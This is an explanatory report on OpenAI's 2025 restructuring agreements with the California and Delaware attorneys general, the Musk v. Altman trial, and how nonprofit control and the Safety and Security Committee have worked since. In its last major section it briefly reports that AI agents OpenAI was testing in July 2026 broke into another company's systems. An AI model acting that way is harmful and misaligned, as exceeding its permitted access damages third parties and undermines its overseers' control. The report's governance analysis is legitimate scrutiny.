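OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, but it had not settled what control would mean. It negotiated that with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over the next five months. The resulting restructuring agreements are a memorandum of understanding with California, dated October 27, 2025, and a statement of no objection that Delaware issued the next day. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions by OpenAI, most of them in both documents.

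### Why two state officials could set terms

A company can normally replace its shares if its board and investors agree. OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to sue, because part of what it wanted to replace belonged to a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to serve. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general had a say because the charity operates and holds assets in that state.

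Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on October 9, 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its first plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal. She wanted the safety mission to rank above profit, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and get a fair share of the money and the technology.

Neither official endorsed the result. California's attorney general promised only not to object, provided that OpenAI had left out no important facts and that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

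During the talks, in September 2025, the officials wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, and warned that they would enforce the company's duty to deploy AI safely. Obsolete noted that OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT treats people in a mental health crisis on October 27, the day of the California agreement. In that agreement OpenAI also promised to keep reducing risks "to teens and others", but the clause sets no standard for how much it must do.

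In the first clause of its agreement with California, OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in the state. The preamble praises the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created there. OpenAI executives had reportedly suggested that the company might leave if it could not restructure, though Sam Altman said he had told Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that it would not threaten to. The California Department of Justice listed the headquarters commitment among its main gains, along with safety and the protection of charitable assets. Keeping an employer in the state does nothing for a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. But Bonta is elected, and a fight that drove OpenAI away would have been hard to explain to voters.

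### Who controls the company

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special kind of share called Class N common stock. As long as it holds this stock, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
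- change the mission in its certificate of incorporation
- sell the company or its major assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that can vote for directors, with some exceptions
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

OpenAI had already offered much of this in its May letter to California, so the attorneys general were mostly making its offer binding.

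Both the Foundation and the company's shareholders can dismiss directors. Under the company's certificate, shareholders need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share carries one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation would need about 90% of their combined shares to reach two-thirds, which is impossible without Microsoft. They also could not choose the replacements. The risk that they remove directors against the Foundation's wishes is small for now, but it grows whenever the company issues new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage.

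The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. Nine people sat on the Foundation's board at closing, and all but Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also joined the company's board. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". But the Foundation's board is responsible for dismissing company directors who neglect the mission, so eight of its nine members would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

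The attorneys general dealt with only part of this problem. They required a second Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, but if that board has nine members, seven would still hold both jobs. Those directors must also take yearly training on the duties of each role. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so a company employee helps teach the directors when to overrule the company.

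Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had backed Musk's lawsuit, told Obsolete that the overlap between the two boards is less harmful than it looks, because Foundation directors have a legal duty to the mission and the attorneys general can enforce it. They can, but they would have to show that a director serving on both boards had made a decision for the company's benefit rather than the mission's.

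The agreements also require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the board decide who qualifies. Obsolete counted four of the eight directors as plausibly not independent: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, another director with outside business interests tied to OpenAI. By that count, only half the board was independent, short of the required majority.

OpenAI also changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reported an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk. Schizer found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, while the old rule required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The change was smaller than it sounds because both rules required five votes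 at closing, out of nine under the old rule and seven under the new one. But Kolter, the one director without a seat on the company's board, can no longer vote on a dismissal. California's agreement contains no rule about dismissing the chief executive.

The Foundation could also give up its control voluntarily. California's agreement lets the Foundation's board decide "whether to relinquish" the Class N stock. If it does, the Foundation loses its right to appoint directors and its vetoes. The board would have to show that giving up the stock served the mission, and an attorney general could sue if it did not. This may become a practical question if OpenAI goes public, because public investors may not like a class of stock that keeps them from choosing directors. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Not For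 Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive.

Murray and Andhov conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) that the Foundation controls the company only "in form" and that OpenAI is in practice a profit-seeking business with a charity among its shareholders. That seems right for most business decisions, but the attorneys general obtained much more on safety.

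### Safety decisions

In its May letter, OpenAI told California that the directors of its new company would balance the mission against stockholders' interests, as in any public benefit corporation (PBC). But under the October agreements, the company's certificate must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

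Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" because of its talks with the two offices, though he did not list them. This is the best evidence that the attorneys general got something OpenAI had not planned to give.

Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion in its first year, but testers find that it could help criminals break into hospital computers. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the money against the danger and release the model. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the $5 billion as a benefit to stockholders, but they could still argue that a delay would deprive patients and scientists of a useful tool, or that a less careful competitor would take the lead. They could even argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission, as its lawyers argued about capital in May, so a board can often describe the same money as serving humanity.

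The agreements make the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) responsible for reviewing how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The SSC must be a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can demand safety measures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The SSC also has an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The Foundation and the company had to put this right in a contract and send California a copy. The committee's chair, initially Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. The chair can still attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and must receive the same information as its directors. The committee's other members may sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's.

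All of these powers depend on what counts as "safety and security", which California's agreement does not define. The mission-only rule covers "all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members in that role, so the committee can bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. The rule would clearly apply to a decision to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It is less clear whether it would apply to lobbying against a safety law, selling a model to the military or cutting safety researchers' computing budget. Each could affect safety, but OpenAI could call any of them an ordinary business matter. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

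The committee's authority comes from a board resolution of September 15, 2024 and the later contract. OpenAI had published neither by September 2026, so the public can't look up the answer. Under the agreement, the approval right should also match "current practice" before the recapitalization, which would not help much if the committee had rarely refused anything.

Another clause requires the company to provide the Foundation with free staff, research and access to its models when the Foundation reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The board could use this clause to give the SSC its own engineers and computing power, which part-time directors would need to check a frontier model themselves.

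### The missing word "safely"

The mission that directors must follow on safety questions is the one in the Foundation's certificate, which does not itself mention safety.

OpenAI's tax return got more attention. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit wrote that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, released in November 2025, dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and states the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", as Fortune (2026) reported. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor who noticed the change, wrote for The Fletcher School that it coincided with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits.

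The statement in a tax return has some legal weight, because the Internal Revenue Service can use it to judge whether a charity is following its mission and still deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026). But the attorneys general held OpenAI to its certificate, so the new tax return did not reduce its obligations to them. Not For Private Gain, which has criticized OpenAI on many other points, marked it as compliant with this term in September 2026, noting no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

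The wording of the certificate matters more. A director who wanted to release a risky model could point out that the mission requires benefit to humanity and contains nothing about caution. A state lawyer could reasonably reply that Jennings's office, when announcing the agreement, described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The lawyer could add that the agreements also cover the OpenAI Charter, which has long-term safety among its principles. Not For Private Gain quotes an interview in which a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not put the Charter's promises in the company's certificate, so they are not directly binding.

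### Reports, notice and enforcement

Unlike an ordinary PBC, OpenAI must report on its mission publicly and at least once a year. The agreement does not specify what the report must cover, so OpenAI could fill it with examples of useful products and leave out times when the SSC asked for a delay.

The attorneys general can ask about those occasions in private. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior company staff must be available to meet them every quarter. Before the agreements, an official who wanted regular information would have had to keep asking for it or open an investigation.

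OpenAI must also warn California at least 21 days before the Foundation agrees to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that weakens the Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The state can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. If OpenAI leaves out required information, the notice does not count as filed. These terms make it harder to rush a change past the state, but they don't give the state a veto. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court to stop the change, possibly within three weeks. The list also doesn't include the Foundation surrendering its Class N stock, though the state could argue that this would be a change of control.

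The only parties to California's agreement are the attorney general and the Foundation, but most of the promises concern the company. If the company broke one, the state's most direct claim would be that the Foundation had failed to make it comply. A lawyer employed by OpenAI's operating business signed for the Foundation, which is legally possible but shows how little separate staff the Foundation had.

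Members of the public aren't parties to the agreement, so a former employee, a donor or a person harmed by a model cannot go to court to enforce it, even if OpenAI plainly breaks it. The agreement sets no fine for a breach and has no end date, but the two parties can cancel it together in writing. A future attorney general with other priorities could therefore release OpenAI from its promises, or just not enforce them.

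Even so, Not For Private Gain argues that state oversight could be more active than before. The attorneys general have less to supervise, but they now have regular meetings and specific promises to check, and it is much easier to prove that OpenAI missed a deadline than that it failed to benefit humanity.

### What the nonprofit lost

The old nonprofit managed the company directly and had the right to govern AGI, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, that exclusion is gone, and the Foundation has no special right over AGI beyond its powers over safety decisions and directors.

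Microsoft could have blocked the recapitalization, and it received a lot in return for agreeing. Its stake was worth about $135 billion at closing, slightly more than the Foundation's. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The largest loss was probably the profit cap, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and gave the nonprofit the rest. The Foundation got ordinary shares in exchange. Whether that was a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

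Under the old terms, the nonprofit would receive all the value OpenAI eventually produced for its owners beyond the combined caps on what investors and employees could receive. Under the new terms, it receives 26% of the total value. The old terms pay the nonprofit more if the total value exceeds about 1.35 times the combined caps (1 ÷ 0.74).

OpenAI has never published C, so the table assumes $1 trillion purely for illustration. The table also leaves out a small capped stake, reportedly about 2%, that the nonprofit held under the old terms.

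| OpenAI's total value (V) | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The last row uses a value that Obsolete derived from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth. A different C would move the break-even point. If C were $5 trillion, for example, the old terms would pay more only above about $6.8 trillion.

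The new terms let the Foundation spend money years earlier and are better for the public if OpenAI becomes just a large company, but the old terms are far better if it builds AGI and earns more than any company in history.

The nonprofit's old claim could still have had value even though OpenAI's valuation at closing was about $500 billion, half the C assumed here, because a valuation is roughly an average over many possible futures. Suppose OpenAI had a 90% chance of ending up worth $100 billion and a 10% chance of ending up worth $4.1 trillion, for an average of $500 billion. Under its old claim, the nonprofit would get nothing in the first case and $3.1 trillion in the second. That averages $310 billion, or 62% of the company's value, while a 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. The odds are invented, but they show why a fair price depended heavily on the chance of an extreme success.

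This helps explain why Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He also thought that control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company, and called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. The states' advisers could see figures he couldn't, and they may have had good reasons to accept 26%. But California's agreement contains no calculation, and outsiders can't check the advisers' calculation without C.

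OpenAI responds to such criticism that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. It gets more shares the higher the price is, but OpenAI has not said how many. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached $5 trillion. At that value, with C at $1 trillion, the old terms would pay the Foundation $2.7 trillion more than its 26% stake, so the warrant would cover only part of the difference.

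Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. This is less likely if the warrant works as OpenAI describes, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, which delaying one model by a few months should hardly affect. The ordinary shares are a more immediate temptation, because halting a release could lower their price at once and leave the Foundation with less money for grants.

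The Foundation's 26% stake also shrinks when the company sells new shares to others. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion, which is about 23% of the $852 billion valuation that CBS News reported in June. A smaller stake lowers the break-even point above which the old terms would give the Foundation more. At 23%, that point is about 1.3C. However, investors who joined under the old terms would also have had capped claims, which would have raised C and therefore the break-even point.

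## Can a founder or donor enforce the original promise in court?

The restructuring agreements leave enforcement to two public officials, who can decide not to act. A founder or donor with the right to sue would not have to wait for them. Elon Musk, who was both a founder and a donor, sued OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman*, and his case got much further than donors' cases usually do. A federal judge ruled that he could sue, and a jury heard three weeks of evidence in April and May 2026. Musk lost because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

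### Why donors usually can't sue

A charitable trust exists when someone holds property that they must use for a public purpose. To prove one in California, a plaintiff must show that the giver meant to create a trust and that it had property and a charitable purpose, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The plaintiff must also have standing to sue and show that the holder broke the trust's terms.

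Donors have traditionally lacked standing to sue. A gift permanently transfers ownership, so a donor who dislikes how a charity spends the money has no property left to protect. Courts also wanted to spare charities "harassing litigation". For a long time, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In 1964 the state's supreme court also allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" to sue, partly because relying on one official was impractical. The Restatement of Trusts, a reference work that California judges often follow, continued to exclude donors until its 2012 edition, which includes them.

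Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on the 2012 edition. In a motion asking her to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) objected that no California court had adopted the change. Its lawyers argued that to sue, a donor needs a right to get the gift back if the charity misuses it, a right Musk had disclaimed. Gonzalez Rogers cited in response a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue UCLA over an endowed chair in surgery. If UCLA broke the gift's conditions, the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor.

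Musk had also not paid OpenAI directly. He gave first through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI before it had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. Such a fund owns the money it receives, and the donor can only recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the funds had followed Musk's recommendations and accepting OpenAI's argument would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

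OpenAI's best argument was that Musk's gifts had no conditions. Under the Restatement, a gift to a hospital creates a trust if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these only repeated its public commitments, which apply to every donation. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor's conditions can match a charity's mission and still be specific, and left for trial whether Musk had set any. Her reading could let many donors sue, since most people give to a charity because of its mission, and a higher court might well find that too generous.

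Being a founder did not help Musk. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he could not sue on the charity's behalf. California also refused his application to sue in the state's name. His case therefore depended on his donations of roughly $38 million, more than a quarter of the $133.2 million in charitable contributions OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020.

### From 26 claims to two

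Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, but withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court on August 5. By November he had added xAI as a plaintiff and was making 26 claims, including racketeering and antitrust violations. These additions made it much harder to present the case as a donor's defense of a charity.

Musk asked the court to stop OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, writing that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk had no written contract. At a hearing in February, she had called his donations, which she then put at $45 million, "a lot of money to do on a handshake", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

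She still took the trust claim seriously. If the donations had created a trust, she said, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", as Fortune (2025) reported. She also cited the "public interest at stake" if OpenAI converted unlawfully, and offered an early trial on the core claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes those issues as "allegedly more urgent in terms of public, not private, considerations". She was much less patient with xAI's claim that OpenAI had told investors not to fund competitors, because xAI supported it with three news articles and could not produce a sworn statement from any investor.

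*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), issued in May, rejected the claim that the founders' emails formed an express contract. It also dismissed the racketeering claims but let Musk rewrite them. It let stand the claims of fraud, breach of charitable trust and breach of an implied contract, meaning one formed by conduct. In October Musk replaced the implied contract claim with one for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense.

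At a hearing in January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, according to New India Abroad. She sent the case to trial. Musk dropped his fraud claims on April 25, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, with the antitrust claims set aside for a possible second phase.

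### What the founders told one another

By 2017 all four founders knew that donations would not pay for AGI. Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to prefer adding a for-profit company. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". On September 20 he lost patience and told the others either to go off on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup".

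Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word that he would also like to continue with it, and in January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit".

Brockman was more candid in his private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained before the trial. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without Musk.

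These notes show that Brockman knew Musk might be relying on assurances that could soon be false, and that he was thinking about his own wealth. He told the jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But the notes are better evidence of dishonesty than of a binding promise. Expressing enthusiasm for a structure does not commit someone to keeping it forever, and someone who promises to try their best can fail without breaking the promise. Musk also made most of his quarterly donations before these exchanges, so he could not have relied on them when he made those gifts.

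Musk's conduct also weakened his case. Altman sent him the draft terms of OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, in August 2018, and Musk did not reply. When OpenAI announced the company in March 2019, Musk asked only that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

In March 2019 Altman wrote that investors were clear they "should never expect a profit". But the court found no evidence that he gave Musk the details of the profit cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

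### The trial

Fortune (2026) explained before the trial that the jury would only advise Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final decision. Musk told the jurors that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He argued that OpenAI had left the nonprofit as a shell after 2019 and, after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, had abandoned open source and safety to enrich investors and insiders.

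Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Asking for the money to go to the nonprofit made his case look less selfish, but dismantling OpenAI's business would have greatly helped his own AI company, xAI.

OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The lawyers said Musk had supported a for-profit company so long as he controlled it, and had sued only after OpenAI succeeded without him and he had started a competitor. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI "under the control of any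 one person, no matter how good their intents are".

The jury did not have to choose between these accounts. A claim for breach of charitable trust must be filed within three years of when the plaintiff discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk sued in August 2024, so that claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the wrong before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years.

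| Date | What Musk knew or could have known |
|---|---|
| 2017 | He began to suspect that he was "being swindled", as he later testified |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him the draft terms of OpenAI LP |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced OpenAI LP |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in it |
| September 2020 | He wrote in public that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
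| **August 2021** | **Cutoff for the charitable trust claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more |
| August 2024 | He filed the federal lawsuit |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have seen the full extent of the change until the 2023 deal. That is hard to reconcile with his public remark in September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, because someone who says this about a charity has good reason to look into it. He made the remark almost four years before he sued.

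### What the court decided

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims had been filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed both claims, as well as a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the jury's finding.

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, or whether Altman and Brockman had unfairly enriched themselves. The jury rejected Musk's account of when he found out about the alleged wrongs, but someone can find out about a real wrong and then wait too long to sue. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, went well beyond the verdict when he called it "substantive" and said the jury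 had found Musk's stories to be "not facts".

The time limit for suing is a serious problem for private enforcement of a mission. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have argued that nothing essential had changed, because a charity still fully controlled the capped-profit company. By 2024, it could argue that he had known for years. A company that moves away from its mission in small steps may never give a donor one clear moment to sue. A written gift agreement would have helped, especially if it had defined a breach and where the money would go if one occurred.

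Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder (2026). In late May, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December.

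Musk's chances on appeal look poor. When he should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on those. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested as much. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal point about timing. Even if Musk won, he would probably get only another chance to prove the claims the jury never reached. OpenAI could also ask the appeals court to rule that donors like him have no standing, which would remove the part of the case most useful to other donors.

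### What a competitor's lawsuit did for other critics

Through his lawsuit, Musk could force OpenAI to hand over documents and make its leaders answer questions under oath, which the campaigners who opposed the restructuring could not do. *The OpenAI Files* included court filings. The case also drew attention to the bylaws on dismissing Altman and produced sworn testimony from the directors who had fired him.

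One of the documents relevant to the campaigners' arguments is a plan to restructure OpenAI that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The plan aimed in part to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", apparently a reference to the bar on private gain. When OpenAI announced such a plan in December 2024, it stressed its need for capital. The earlier document suggests that OpenAI's leaders also saw the nonprofit's control as a legal problem for a commercial business.

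When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard of OpenAI's commercial plans in 2018, he wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

The case also revealed figures for the profit caps, which OpenAI had kept private. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, but only six times its money on the $2 billion it invested in 2021 and, at first, on the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023. An OpenAI witness said OpenAI LP could pay out a total "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit received the rest. At a company value of $500 billion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit more than its 26% stake if the combined caps were below $370 billion. Later investors had probably pushed the total higher by 2025, so this does not prove that the nonprofit got a bad deal, but critics can ask whether the combined caps were below that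 threshold.

Musk's involvement also hurt the other critics considerably. It helped OpenAI portray them as a competitor's allies, and the court rules that let Musk's lawyers obtain Brockman's notes also let OpenAI subpoena nonprofits. OpenAI then won at trial, and its lawyers could present the victory as proof that it had kept to its mission.

Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Few donors could have afforded the lawsuit, and Musk, who could, was running a competing company. The attorneys general have no such conflict of interest, and a claim by either of them would not depend on what Musk knew in 2021. But both had already agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, so they are now more likely to ask whether OpenAI is keeping the promises it made in return.

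## Has nonprofit control of OpenAI worked since the 2025 agreement?

OpenAI has kept most of the terms that outsiders can check. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the OpenAI Foundation committee that can halt a release, has asked for delays and got them. But in July 2026, nine months after the agreements, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. No public record shows whether the committee knew about the warning signs. In November, California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation.

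### Which terms has OpenAI kept?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that had opposed the restructuring, checked all 20 concessions against public information. It found that OpenAI had kept five and was "potentially noncompliant" with three. It presumed OpenAI was complying with another eight, and rated the other four as partly kept, uncertain or not yet due.

Four of the five terms OpenAI has kept only required it to leave things as they were. Its headquarters are still in San Francisco, the Charter is still on its website, the mission has not changed, and the Foundation still holds the special stock that lets it appoint the company's directors. Another eight terms are presumed kept only because no breach has become public. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI's leaders are meeting the attorneys general as often as they must, or how frank they are.

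The terms that matter most for control have a more mixed record.

| Term | Public evidence by early December 2026 | Not For Private Gain's verdict in September |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require safety measures and halt releases | Its chair testified to two formal requests for delay | Compliant |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 | Not yet due |
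| Company directors consider only the mission on safety | The rule is in the company's certificate; the July incident raised doubts about practice | Potentially noncompliant |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | No known oversight staff | Potentially noncompliant |
| Most company directors are independent | Only Altman works for OpenAI, but several others do business with it | Potentially noncompliant |
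| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | No report has come to light | Not yet due |

The first anniversary of the agreements passed in late October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a mission report by early December. The agreements call for one "at least annually" but set no date, so OpenAI might argue that a report before the end of the year would be on time.

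Not For Private Gain had suggested eight subjects for it, including which decisions count as "safety and security", when the SSC had used its powers, and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asked how OpenAI would carry out its stop-and-assist commitment, the Charter's promise to help a careful competitor that was close to building AGI.

### The committee's record

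Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, gave the best evidence in favor of nonprofit control when he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its greatest power by dismissing the chief executive, but it had to reinstate him within days. The SSC has used a smaller power several times without a public fight. Such small interventions may be more useful than dramatic ones because staff and investors have little reason to revolt over a request for more test results.

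Still, Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee had asked for the delays. The board gave the committee its authority in September 2024, so some of the delays may predate the agreements. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may accept the committee's judgment, or the committee may never have asked for anything that would cost OpenAI much money. A delay could mean holding back a minor model for a week or the flagship for three months.

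The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff to help them check the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to run its grants, and it still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

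A charity needs some way to check what the laboratory tells it, though it doesn't need a research laboratory of its own. Taylor's description doesn't include this checking.

The company may not be in breach, because the Foundation's board decides what help it needs. If the board never asked for engineers, the directors are at fault.

### Directors with two jobs and outside interests

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the overlap has barely shrunk since the recapitalization. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September but not the company's. He and Kolter can ask harder questions than the directors who serve on both boards, but those nine can outvote them if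 they vote together.

Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten directors in office before Christiano arrived as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Nubank, BNY, and the companies that Taylor and Adam D'Angelo run are OpenAI customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund. Altman has stakes in several of OpenAI's suppliers and partners. OpenAI nevertheless describes every Foundation director it lists except Altman as independent.

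The Musk trial revealed more about these interests. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreements, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held Cerebras equity. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. Someone who profits when OpenAI buys more chips or electricity has a personal reason to want it to keep expanding.

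### How reliable is the October report card?

The *OpenAI Report Card* is almost certainly the work of EyesOnOpenAI, because it refers to a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as its writers' own. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes the coalition as more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, and reports that it sent Bonta such a letter that month. In it, the coalition urged him to revisit the 2025 deal. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition also wanted him to investigate the Cerebras contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details about it from his office.

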